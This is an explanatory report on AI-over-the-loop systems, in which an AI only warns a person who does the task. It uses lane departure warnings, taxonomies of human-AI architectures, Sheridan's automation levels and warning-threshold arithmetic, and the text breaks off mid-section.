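# AI systems that warn people without acting: AI-over-the-loop architectures and the question of who takes the initiative

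## What does it mean for an AI to warn a person without acting?

In an AI-over-the-loop architecture, a person does a task while an AI system watches on its own initiative and can influence the outcome only indirectly, mainly by warning or informing that person. Lane departure warning in a car is an everyday example. A camera tracks the painted lines, and the steering wheel vibrates when the car starts to drift across one, but the driver has to steer the car back.

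This report uses "architecture" as Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber, two systems engineers at the George Washington University, use it, to mean how a task is divided between people and AI and how the two relate to each other. A car's ability to steer itself is part of its architecture, while the choice of a beep or a vibration to warn the driver is a design detail.

### The loop, the primary actor and the control surface

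The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again to see the effect. Driving works the same way. The driver sees where the car is in its lane, decides whether to correct it, turns the wheel and sees the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) divides such a loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and points out that AI sometimes replaces all of it and sometimes only a part. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) assumes that the machine runs the same loop as the person beside it. Under that assumption, a lane departure warning system senses the lines and computes that the car is leaving them, but it cannot intervene. It can only vibrate, so the driver has to complete the loop by steering.

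In ordinary speech, being "in the loop" means being informed. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates this information loop from the control loop. It traces the technical picture to a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, in which a circuit of sensor, controller and actuator extends to include a human operator. Someone in a control loop can change things, not just learn about them. A machine that only warns works through both loops, as when a warning system informs a driver, who controls the car.

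Most existing terms describe the human's position relative to a machine that does the work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial instruction. AI-over-the-loop reverses these roles, so the person does the work and the machine watches. In conference slides, Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) described such systems as AI playing the role that humans usually play.

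Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, identify the primary actor as the party whose action is strictly necessary to complete the loop. In a car with lane departure warning, this is the driver, because the car can reach its destination without the warning but not without the driver. The term "primary actor" also appears in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the "levels" of driving automation. SAE defines a person's role by the design of the system, regardless of how well the person performs it. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, as is one who has fallen asleep at the wheel and needs a warning.

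The control surface is the means by which someone directly operates the task, such as the steering wheel and brakes in a car or a prescription order in a hospital. An overseer may have direct or only indirect access to it. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, classifies warnings, information and changes to set points as indirect influence. Warnings and information clearly fit that category, but set points fit awkwardly. A set point is a target value, such as the speed that a cruise control tries to hold, and a machine that lowers it slows the car whether or not the driver notices.

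Warning and acting can be hard to tell apart when the driver feels both through the steering wheel. Ford sells a Lane-Keeping Alert, which vibrates the wheel to imitate a rumble strip, and a Lane-Keeping Aid, which applies torque to the wheel to guide the car toward the centre of the lane. If the driver does nothing, only the torque changes the car's course.

### One drifting car, several arrangements

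Suppose a car on a highway drifts toward the line on its right because the driver is looking at a phone. What happens next depends on how the engineers divided the task between the driver and the AI. Singh and Szajnfarber use driving to show that this division is a choice.

The most modest arrangement is lane departure warning. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022) defines it as a system that alerts the driver as the car approaches or crosses lane markings. The document is a list of common names that six American organisations (AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE) asked carmakers to adopt. After the alert, it is up to the driver to steer the car back.

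According to SAE's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024), lane keeping assistance steers automatically when the car leaves its lane and the driver has not used a turn signal or otherwise shown an intention to change lanes. The driver can override it at any time. In this AI-on-the-loop arrangement, the driver is still the primary actor, but the machine briefly has direct access to the controls.

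Parking assistance starts when the driver requests it. The driver picks a space and hands over the steering, but may still have to work the accelerator, brake or gears. Such a system would not help the driver with the phone, who has not asked for help and does not know it is needed.

In an autonomous mode the machine drives and the person monitors it, an arrangement called supervisory control. A drift would now be the machine's mistake, and the person would have to catch it. This division is less clear in many cars on the market, which offer what *Clearing the Confusion* calls active driving assistance. The car centres itself in the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise constantly. The machine may do nearly all the steering for an hour, yet the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, sums up the driver's part as "You Drive, You Monitor". According to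 a handout on SAE's levels from PAVE (2026), an education group for automated vehicles, the change comes at Level 3, from which point upward the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is engaged.

The SAE levels, the best-known way of sorting driving technology, do not separate machines that warn from machines that act. The handout lists lane departure warning beside automatic emergency braking, as features "limited to providing warnings and momentary assistance". SAE groups them because its levels depend on whether a machine performs part of the driving on a sustained basis, and a second of braking is not sustained. But someone who wants to know whether a machine can operate the controls at all needs to distinguish the two.

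Product names also don't reliably show whether a system only warns the driver or also steers. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) found that educational materials use "Lane Departure Prevention" and "Lane Keeping Assist" both for lane departure warning and for the technology that steers. A buyer who knows only the name therefore can't tell whether the car will vibrate the steering wheel as a warning or turn it.

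The overlap in names is understandable, since the hardware overlaps too. Ford's system watches the lane markings with one forward-facing camera, and a menu lets the driver choose "Alert Only", "Aid Only" or "Both". With "Both" selected, the car steers first and vibrates the wheel only if the drift continues. Volvo Cars' *Adjusting lane keeping aid* describes a similar menu, with vibration alone or steering and vibration together. A driver can therefore switch from AI-over-the-loop to AI-on-the-loop by pressing a few buttons, while the car keeps using the same camera. Sometimes another person has chosen the starting mode. When a Ford detects a MyKey, a key that an owner can program with restrictions for other drivers, the system comes on by default in alert mode.

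In an older research system, the same program can either warn the driver or steer the car, depending on where engineers send its steering command. *RALPH: Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* (Pomerleau, 1995) describes a vision program from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute that samples an image of the road and works out how sharply the road curves and how far the car sits from the centre of its lane. It then uses these measurements to compute a steering command. A warning system can compare that command with the driver's actual steering and alert the driver when the two disagree. Alternatively, the command can go straight to a steering motor, as it did on the institute's test vehicle, the Navlab 5. The institute also planned to run the same program in a passive mode, in which it would neither warn nor steer but only record how test drivers normally hold their lane.

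Steering the car requires a motor that a warning system doesn't need. It is also riskier, because an error in the computed command moves the car, while the same error in a warning system would at worst startle or annoy the driver.

### A recent name for old devices

The phrase "AI-over-the-loop" is only a few years old. Singh and Szajnfarber's 2023 slides already included AI overseeing people, and a working paper followed in August 2024. Their 2025 paper, *Preposition Salad*, set out a framework that places both humans and AI in, on, over, along and under the loop, because inconsistent use of terms like "human-in-the-loop" had left it unclear what kind of oversight people meant. *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, another set of their slides, criticizes policy discussion for covering only some of the possible arrangements, and counts eleven where others had distinguished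 two.

Few people seem to have taken up the term "AI-over-the-loop", and its inventors do not always use it. Their 2026 article in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), reports a simulation of 21 architectures for an unmanned vehicle that crosses a minefield. In one group, AI-on-the-loop, the machine overrules the human's reading of a road when its confidence is at least five per cent higher. None of the 21 has a machine that merely warns the human to look again, perhaps because modelling one would require an extra assumption about how often a warned person changes their mind. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, prefer a rival term, "AI-in-the-loop", for systems in which the human is in control and the AI gives support. Their description is broad enough to cover both a machine that volunteers a warning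 and one that answers only when asked.

The devices are much older than any of these labels. RALPH dates from the mid-1990s, and *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) reported tests that included a 2,850-mile coast-to-coast drive. According to the journalist Laursen, carmakers have been warning drivers about lane drift since 2001, but the early systems relied on simple image processing and worked only with clear lines and good visibility.

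Many such devices use no machine learning. A lane detector can use fixed mathematical procedures to find sharp changes of brightness in a camera image, then look for straight lines among them. Some devices don't use a camera. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Improved In-Vehicle Lane Departure Warning System Approaches Commercial Use* (2021) describes a system that takes a reference heading for each road from the position data of the car's earlier trips and uses it to detect an unintended departure. Calling some of these devices "AI" stretches the term, but experience with them still matters for newer ones, because a system counts as AI-over-the-loop based on its role alongside the person, regardless of how it computes.

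### Four outcomes and a base rate

At any moment the car either is or is not drifting dangerously, and the system either warns or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The system warns | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The car is drifting** | Hit | Miss |
| **The car is not drifting** | False alarm | Correct silence |

False alarms have ordinary causes. Slight errors in a digital map caused an earlier version of the Minnesota system to warn that a car was leaving a curved road when it was following the curve. Volvo Cars says faded or partly hidden road markings can cause unwanted warnings. Missed warnings also have ordinary causes. Ford states that its system works only above 40 miles an hour and needs to detect at least one lane marking, and that a dirty windshield may stop it from working. A driver who gets no warning therefore can't tell from that alone whether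 the system has checked the lane and found nothing wrong or isn't checking at all. Ford marks the difference by turning the lane icon on the display from white to grey, but this only helps if the driver looks at it.

Sorting warnings into these categories requires deciding what counts as danger. Suppose a driver deliberately crosses the line without signalling, to give a cyclist more room, and the steering wheel vibrates. An engineer checking the camera might record a hit because the car did cross the line, but for the driver it was a false alarm because there was no danger.

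The four outcomes also measure the warning's accuracy, not its effect on the car. If the driver sleeps through the vibration, a hit ends the same way as a miss. A false alarm affects the car only if the driver reacts to it, perhaps by jerking the wheel needlessly. When the machine can steer, both its correct and mistaken detections directly change how the car moves.

The proportion of warnings that are hits rather than false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the danger is actually present. Unintended drifts are rare, so a lane departure warning system has far more opportunities to give a false alarm than a hit. Even if it errs in only a tiny fraction of harmless moments, its false alarms can outnumber its hits. A larger share of the same system's warnings will be warranted if the driver is someone going home exhausted after a night shift, who is more likely to drift.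 For the same reason, a test-track trial in which engineers stage one drift after another can show how reliably a system catches drifts, but may give a poor idea of how often its warnings will be correct on an ordinary commute.

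## Who has to make the first move in each arrangement of person and machine?

A lane departure warning and a voice assistant that reads out the tyre pressure both leave the driving to the driver. The driver has to ask the assistant, but the warning comes unasked. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) classifies human-AI architectures by whose action the task needs, whose initiative brings in the other party, and whether that party has direct or indirect access to the control surface. The second criterion separates the warning from the assistant.

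### Three questions and eight names

The primary actor is the party that must act for the task to get done. When someone writes an email, the primary actor is the writer, even if a spelling checker is running. When a spam filter sorts incoming mail, the filter is the primary actor, because it does the sorting whether or not the mailbox's owner looks at the mail.

The question of initiative applies to the party that the task could do without. If a person is the primary actor, an AI that acts on its own initiative oversees the person, and an AI that waits to be asked assists. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, calls this the difference between oversight and delegation. The primary actor starts delegation by handing something over, whereas an overseer chooses when to step in.

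Autocorrect and a red underline differ on the question about access, because autocorrect changes the text while the underline leaves the correction to the writer. The answers for the word processor and the spam filter produce eight names.

| Name | Who does the task | Who starts the interaction | The other party's access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-on-the-loop** | Person | AI | Direct | Autocorrect replaces a misspelled word |
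| **AI-over-the-loop** | Person | AI | Indirect | A red line appears under the word |
| **AI-along-the-loop** | Person | Person | Direct | The writer tells the program to shorten a paragraph, and it does |
| **AI-under-the-loop** | Person | Person | Indirect | The writer asks for synonyms and gets a list |
| **Human-on-the-loop** | AI | Person | Direct | The owner moves a message out of the junk folder |
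| **Human-over-the-loop** | AI | Person | Indirect | The owner makes the filter stricter |
| **Human-along-the-loop** | AI | AI | Direct | The filter leaves a doubtful message for the owner to file |
| **Human-under-the-loop** | AI | AI | Indirect | The filter asks whether the owner knows the sender, then files the message itself |

Singh and Szajnfarber use "human-in-the-loop" only for cases in which neither party can finish the task alone. In a "human approver" arrangement, the AI presents one plan and waits for consent, as when a phone asks permission to install an update. A "human selector" chooses among several plans. For example, a booking assistant might find three flights and buy the one the traveller picks. In a "human-AI team", both parties do part of the work. Some parking systems, for instance, steer the car while the driver works the pedals.

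The parking example also shows that the classification depends on where the task begins and ends. Both the driver and the car have to act in the parking manoeuvre itself, but over the whole trip the driver is the primary actor and calls on the car for help near the end, which makes the arrangement AI-along-the-loop. Singh's dissertation therefore makes choosing a level of analysis the first step in designing such a system, before allocating tasks.

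The classification divides human oversight more finely than AI oversight. A person with direct access can veto an action before it is final or take over while the machine is running. A person with indirect access can redirect the machine as it runs or give it feedback afterwards. One could also divide AI oversight by time. A car that vibrates the steering wheel during a drift and a car that lists the driver's drifts at the end of the trip are both AI-over-the-loop, but only the vibration comes in time for the driver to correct the drift.

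### The reverse of supervisory control

Supervisory control includes both human-on-the-loop and human-over-the-loop, because in both a machine does the task and a person decides when to step in. AI-over-the-loop differs from supervisory control on all three questions.

The arrangements differ most obviously in who does the work. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had created more and more jobs over the previous 15 years in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. In AI-over-the-loop, the machine does the long, mostly uneventful monitoring while the person stays busy with the task.

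The initiative also shifts when the machine becomes the overseer. A human supervisor has to notice that the machine is going wrong before stepping in. When the machine oversees the person, it has to detect the problem, and then the person has to notice its warning. The person is at least already at the scene, which a supervisor may not be. In their 2026 article for INCOSE's magazine, Singh and Szajnfarber give the example of the robotaxi company Waymo, whose remote staff help guide cars out of problems the cars can't solve alone. Waymo has fewer of these staff than cars, because few cars need help at any one time. But when power outages in San Francisco stalled many cars at once, it was no longer safe to assume that the ordinary staffing level would be enough. The article describes this arrangement as oversight. If the car calls for help, however, the classification would make it human-along-the-loop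 or human-under-the-loop, depending on whether the staff operate the car or only advise it.

A human supervisor can often take over the controls, but a machine that only warns never can. Even human-over-the-loop, the closest mirror image of AI-over-the-loop, differs slightly from it. A mailbox owner who makes the filter stricter can count on it to apply the new setting, but a warned driver may carry on as before.

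This asymmetry explains why changing set points, which the dissertation counts as indirect influence, suits a person overseeing a machine better than an AI overseeing a person. A person can change a machine's settings to influence it without operating it. In "executive command", an arrangement of this sort modeled by Singh and Szajnfarber, the person tells a vehicle's AI to choose roads conservatively or aggressively, and the AI then chooses them. A person has no equivalent setting for an AI to change. An AI that lowers a cruise control's target speed is controlling another machine, so "AI-over-the-loop" should exclude set-point changes if the term is meant to imply that the outcome still depends on the person.

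### What a scale from manual to automatic leaves out

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' manipulators and sensors. They are best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. A little higher, the computer offers options, and then it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upward, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person.

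Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, though it looks like another small increase. They compare a person whose approval the machine needs to a gate, and a person who can only veto to a switch. If the first person falls asleep, nothing happens, but if the second does, the machine proceeds.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), adapting the work of the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, describe two modes of the American Patriot missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it.

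Lane departure warning does not fit well on the scale. The driver does all the steering, as at the bottom level, but at that level the computer gives no help. If the vibration counted as a recommendation to steer back, the system would move up a few levels. It would then share a level with a program that recommends a course only when the driver asks, and the scale would not show the difference in initiative.

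The scale addresses initiative only near the top. At level 8 the computer tells the person what it has done if the person asks, and at level 9 it tells the person if it "decides" that the person should know. Both levels describe reports on work the machine has already finished. The scale has no similar pair of levels for a machine that watches someone else work.

AI-on-the-loop poses a different problem. Automatic emergency braking works without the driver's approval, as a highly automatic machine does, yet a driver may go years without triggering it. A single level of automation can't describe both the second of braking and the years of driving.

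A revision that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000 partly fixes this. It rates stages such as gathering information and carrying out an action separately, so a warning system can score high on the first and low on the second, which distinguishes it from a machine that acts. But as Baum and Laux point out, each stage still has a continuum of increasing machine authority, which does not record who starts the interaction.

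### Names that have changed places

The names for these arrangements have changed. In their 2023 slides, Singh and Szajnfarber used "AI-under-the-loop" for AI that takes over the role of the human overseer. By September 2025 the term meant almost the opposite, AI that gives a person information on request, and AI that oversees was called "AI-on" or "AI-over" the loop.

The classification of approval has also changed. The 2025 slides put a human who must approve each plan under "human-in-the-loop", among the cases where both parties have to act. Singh's dissertation counts approval and selection as direct oversight. Baum and Laux would reject that classification, because they define an overseer as someone the process can run without. They argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is necessary to the process but doesn't oversee it.

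Other researchers have changed the meanings of these terms when repeating them. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 134 studies, credit Singh and Szajnfarber with five configurations and describe human-under-the-loop as the use of AI to control or influence human behaviour. In Singh and Szajnfarber's own classification, the human under the loop is someone the AI consults for information while it does the work. Under the review's description, a driver who receives a lane departure warning would be a "human-under-the-loop", because the warning influences the driver's behaviour, even though the driver is doing all the driving. The review also describes human-along-the-loop as people and AI doing related tasks in parallel, whereas in the original the AI hands a task over to a person. It leaves out the four names that begin with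 "AI", including AI-over-the-loop.

*Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025, in *Systems Engineering*) probably has the fullest version, and its subtitle applies "in/on/Over/Under/Along" to both humans and AI. Because the meanings of the prepositions have shifted so much, it is safer to describe an arrangement by the answers to the three questions and use its name only as shorthand for them.

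### When does the first move happen?

The question about initiative is the hardest of the three to answer, because people usually set a machine up before it interrupts anyone. For example, a banking app might notify a customer when the balance falls below a hundred pounds. The customer in a sense asked for the message by choosing the figure, but didn't choose when it would arrive and may have forgotten about the setting by then.

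A sleeper chooses the exact minute when an alarm clock will ring. The bank's customer chooses only a rule, and the app checks the account to determine when it applies. If the bank also runs a fraud detector that it has trained on past transactions, the customer doesn't even choose the rule. All three interrupt people without a request at that moment, but the person decides much more in advance with the clock than with the detector. It seems natural to credit the detector with initiative, but odd to credit the clock with any.

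Someone who signs up for flood alerts makes a single request and may get messages for years. The same person could instead look up the river level every morning, which would be AI-under-the-loop. If they forgot to look one morning, they could miss a flood that a subscriber would still hear about.

A muted app can't take the initiative. If it keeps a list of what it would have reported, and its owner can open that list, the app is AI-under-the-loop until the owner unmutes it. If it keeps no list, the person and the machine don't interact while the app is muted.

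Sometimes people have no say in whether they receive warnings. Suppose a haulage firm switches on drowsiness alerts in its lorries and locks the setting. When an alert sounds, the interaction is the same as it would be for a driver who had bought the device. Whether the driver agreed to the monitoring is a separate question from who starts each interaction.

Initiative could be judged at the moment of the warning, when the system is configured or when it is deployed. Only the moment of the warning preserves the distinction that the classification needs, which is whether a person must realise that they need help. If deployment counted, every machine in use would operate on human initiative, because somebody switched it on, and no system would be AI-over-the-loop. Judging by configuration would be strange, because the same vibration in the same car would count as AI-over-the-loop for a driver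 who had never opened the settings menu, but not for one who had chosen a sensitivity.

The other two times still matter, since whoever controls the settings can decide how often the machine interrupts and whether anyone can stop it. Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous control, in which a person watches and can correct a decision as it happens, from anticipatory control, in which the person sets limits in advance and can revise them later based on experience. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which works too fast for the driver to correct, though a driver who can adjust its sensitivity still shapes how it behaves. Similarly, a driver who adjusts a lane departure warning has anticipatory control over it, even though the machine starts each warning. Baum and Laux also borrow the EU AI Act's distinction between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses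 it under its own authority. In the lorry example, the haulage firm is the deployer and has the anticipatory control that the driver lacks.

Regulators now also face the question of who takes the initiative. According to a post on Futurium, a European Commission website, UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance allows a car to begin a lane change without the driver's confirmation. The car must first give a visual cue, together with a sound or vibration, for at least three seconds, and the driver must be able to reject or override the manoeuvre. The cue resembles a warning because the machine starts the interaction and tells the driver something. But if the driver does nothing, the car changes lanes, whereas after a lane departure warning it stays on the course set by the driver's own steering. The cue therefore gives the driver time to veto an action the car will otherwise take, and distinguishing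 it from a warning requires knowing what happens if the person ignores it.

### Does a warning that changes nothing count?

If the steering wheel vibrates and the driver ignores it, the machine has started an interaction but has not changed where the car goes. This leaves open whether the machine contributed anything.

Baum and Laux define a human as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an output without that human's contribution. They call this role constitutive. They define a human as on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the human's intervention could prevent, modify or override that output. They call this role corrective.

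The definitions concern humans who oversee AI, but one can swap the parties. The driver's steering is constitutive, because without it the trip doesn't happen. The warning system's role is corrective if a warning changes where the car goes in at least one way the trip could unfold. It doesn't matter that the change passes through the driver, because Baum and Laux allow an overseer to intervene on the person inside the process as well as on the machine or the final output.

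A system can still have a corrective role when a driver ignores one vibration, because the definition describes the process as a whole. For a particular outcome, Baum and Laux use a stricter test: the intervention must have been a necessary part of how that outcome came about. A vibration that wakes a driver who then steers back passes this test. An ignored vibration fails, as does one that comes when the driver has already begun to steer back, even though an observer might well credit the system with that correction.

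A system that could never change anything fails even the test for the process. If its warning is too quiet to hear over the engine, or always comes after the car has left the road, it can't change how any trip goes, so it records danger but doesn't oversee anyone. Being able to change something is a useful minimum requirement for the term AI-over-the-loop, but a low one, since a warning that makes a difference once in ten thousand trips meets it.

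Silence is harder to classify. Baum and Laux consider a human overseer who watches and decides not to intervene. They say this decision makes no causal difference to the output but is not idle, because the overseer would have prevented a defective output. A silent warning system offers a weaker assurance. If the car had drifted, the system would only have warned the driver, and whether that prevented anything would have depended on the driver. Silence can also make a causal difference when the person being watched knows about the overseer, as when a driver glances at a phone because the wheel has stayed still.

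An ignored warning may still affect later decisions. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a clinician in an intensive care unit works with an AI early-warning system for a long time, and the clinician's view of which changes in patients are dangerous gradually comes to match the system's predictive models. This influence persists even when the clinician overrides the system, so an alert that didn't change one patient's treatment could affect how the clinician treats the next.

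Baum and Laux classify a clinician who receives alerts from a machine as human-on-the-loop. The same arrangement is also a standard case of AI-over-the-loop, and both descriptions are correct because they concern different processes. Baum and Laux describe the production of alerts, which the machine does by default and the clinician can correct by adjusting thresholds or changing priorities. In the treatment of the patient, the clinician does the work and the machine can only influence it. Each party therefore oversees the other, and a rule that requires "human oversight" of the alerts does not address how well the alerts oversee the treatment.

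### A minefield without warnings

If an arrangement's name marks a real difference, changing the arrangement should change the result even when the person and the machine stay the same. Singh and Szajnfarber tested this in a simulation. Their 2026 article for INCOSE's magazine describes it in most detail. An unmanned ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, a quarter of them mined in the main comparison. A drone scans the road ahead, a simulated human or AI classifies it as clear or not, and the vehicle takes it or looks for another. A vehicle that hits a mine isn't destroyed but loses an hour while the mine is removed. The 21 architectures come from combining seven ways of dividing the classification with three ways of choosing a new road, and the simulation ran 5,000 times in each environment.

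The simulation imitated fatigue by making the human slightly less accurate with each decision. On larger maps, which require more decisions, the arrangements that relied on a human alone or on a human's approval ran into more mines, while the AI working alone performed consistently. Changing the terrain changed the ranking. An arrangement that sent each type of terrain to whichever party classified it better did well on large maps, but lost its advantage where the terrain was all one type. Singh and Szajnfarber conclude that no architecture is best everywhere, and that anyone who tests an AI system should test the arrangement around it as well as the model.

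The accuracy figures and the rate of fatigue are assumptions, so the simulation can't show how tired people really behave. It also doesn't cover warnings, because AI-over-the-loop is missing from both the architectures in the 2025 slides and the later 21. AI-on-the-loop held up much better on large maps than a human alone, but it would be risky to assume the same of AI-over-the-loop, because an AI on the loop can overrule the tired human. If the AI could only warn, the tired human would have to reconsider the road, and fatigue might affect that decision too.

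In AI-along-the-loop, the simulated human calls on the AI when the human's own confidence falls below a set level. The 2026 version assumes that everyone's confidence exactly equals their accuracy, so the human always knows when to ask. Real people can be confident and wrong, and then they have no reason to ask for help. A machine that speaks up unasked has the greatest advantage over one that waits in these cases, provided it is right. AI models are also often convincingly wrong, according to the same article in INCOSE's magazine.

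## How should a system decide when to warn?

A warning system usually has only a noisy measurement of danger, such as a camera's estimate of how far a car is from the lane line, so its designers must choose how strong the evidence has to be before the system interrupts anyone. To choose well, they need to know how often danger occurs, what harm a needless warning does, and what the person would do without a warning.

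### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 100 situations. A detector catches 90% of the dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the safe situations. Out of 10,000 situations, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, and it flags 990 of those. Only 90 of its 1,080 warnings are warranted, which gives a positive predictive value of about 8%.

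Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates:

Positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate in this formula is the share of safe situations that the detector flags, which is 10% here. It is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false, which is 92% here.

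The warnings still carry information. Before a warning, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. The detector is nine times as likely to flag a dangerous situation as a safe one, so after a warning the odds are nine times higher, or 1 to 11. Silence is also informative, because only about 1 in 900 unflagged situations is dangerous (10 of 8,920).

Catching more dangers would barely improve the positive predictive value. If the detector caught all 100, about 9% of its warnings would be warranted. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise that share to 48%.

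An alert that is usually warranted in a staged test can be mostly false in ordinary use, where the danger is rarer. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. In one condition, the alert flagged 42 of 46 conflicts and 16 of 34 harmless passes, so about 70% of alerts were warranted. If only 1 aircraft in 100 had been on a conflicting course, the same hit and false alarm rates would have meant that about 2% were warranted. Wickens and Colcombe point out that conflicts are much rarer in real airspace, and that well over half the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

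### Deriving a warning threshold

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what is at stake. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a general rule for when software should offer unrequested help. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

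Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, based on whether the user wanted the service and whether the program provided it. The program should act when acting has a higher expected value than not acting. Expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The same reasoning applies to warnings if "danger is present" replaces "the user wants the service".

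Let C be the cost of a needless warning, compared with staying silent when all is well. Let B be the net benefit of a warranted warning, compared with staying silent when there is danger. If the probability of danger is p, a warning gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worth giving when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + B).

If C is 1 and B is 49, the warning threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The detector with the 8% positive predictive value is then well worth having, because out of every twelve warnings, one gains 49 and eleven lose 1 each, for a net gain of 38.

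Many detectors produce a measurement rather than a probability, so engineers need to translate the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. The system should warn when its measurement is at least this many times as likely under danger as under safety:

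((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (C ÷ B)

If only the base rate changes, the answer is about 2 at a base rate of 1 in 100 and about 20 at 1 in 1,000. A setting that suits a dangerous road would therefore be far too sensitive on a quiet one, even with the same camera and driver.

The threshold also varies from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut could also ask the user before doing anything. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted appointment but less useful than a wanted one, so it works best when the probability that the user wants help is in the middle range. The program therefore had two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting, and a system that can only warn doesn't need the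 higher one.

LookOut let users set both thresholds themselves. Users know best how much an interruption bothers them, but they may not know how often danger occurs or how good the detector is. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect.

### When the person has to do the rest

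In an AI-over-the-loop system, the benefit B also depends on the person being warned. LookOut opened the calendar itself, but a warning achieves nothing if the driver has already seen the danger or doesn't respond in time.

Both possibilities can go into the calculation. Let p be the probability of danger, as before. Let m be the probability that the person has not noticed it, and c the probability that a person who has not noticed will respond in time once warned. Let L be the loss that a timely response averts, and k the cost of interrupting, which the person pays whether or not the warning is warranted. The expected benefit is the loss averted multiplied by the probability that everything needed to avert it happens, so a warning is worth giving when

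p × m × c × L > k.

Dividing both sides by m × c × L gives the threshold, k ÷ (m × c × L). If nobody notices the danger unaided and everybody responds, m and c are both 1. With L at 50 and k at 1, the threshold is then 2%. This matches the earlier result because a warranted warning has a net benefit of 50 − 1 = 49. Lowering m or c raises the threshold.

The following figures are invented for illustration. In each case, L stays at 50, k stays at 1, and the probability of danger given the evidence is 8%.

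| Situation | m | c | Expected benefit | Threshold | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | No |
| Drowsy driver | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5% | Yes |
| Drowsy driver, warning comes late | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 25% | No |

Only one of the warnings in the three rows is worth giving, even though the detector and the danger are the same in all of them. A system that monitors the road but not the driver can't distinguish between the rows.

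The probabilities in the condition depend on one another, so c should be the chance that someone who has missed the danger responds to the warning. A person who missed it while asleep may be harder to alert than one who was looking at a phone. The cost k should include annoyance, the chance that a startled driver swerves, and any tendency for false alarms to make people respond less to later warnings, which researchers have studied at length in experiments.

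*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an algorithm, TeamRules, that uses similar quantities. It estimates how likely a particular person is to accept a piece of advice and accounts for the effort of reconciling the advice with what the person already thinks. It stays silent if the estimated chance of acceptance is below 50%. A fixed cut-off seems too crude for serious dangers. If there is a 50% chance of a loss of 1,000 and the person hasn't noticed the danger, a warning with only a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected benefit of 50.

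### Two detectors in series

A warned person usually looks at the situation before acting, and may decide that the machine is wrong. The condition leaves this out because it treats the person as someone who either notices or doesn't. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models the alarm and the operator in factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms as two detectors in series. The alarm produces a preliminary result, which the operator checks against the data and confirms or rejects before acting. Both detectors are imperfect, and their errors partly coincide because they monitor the same process.

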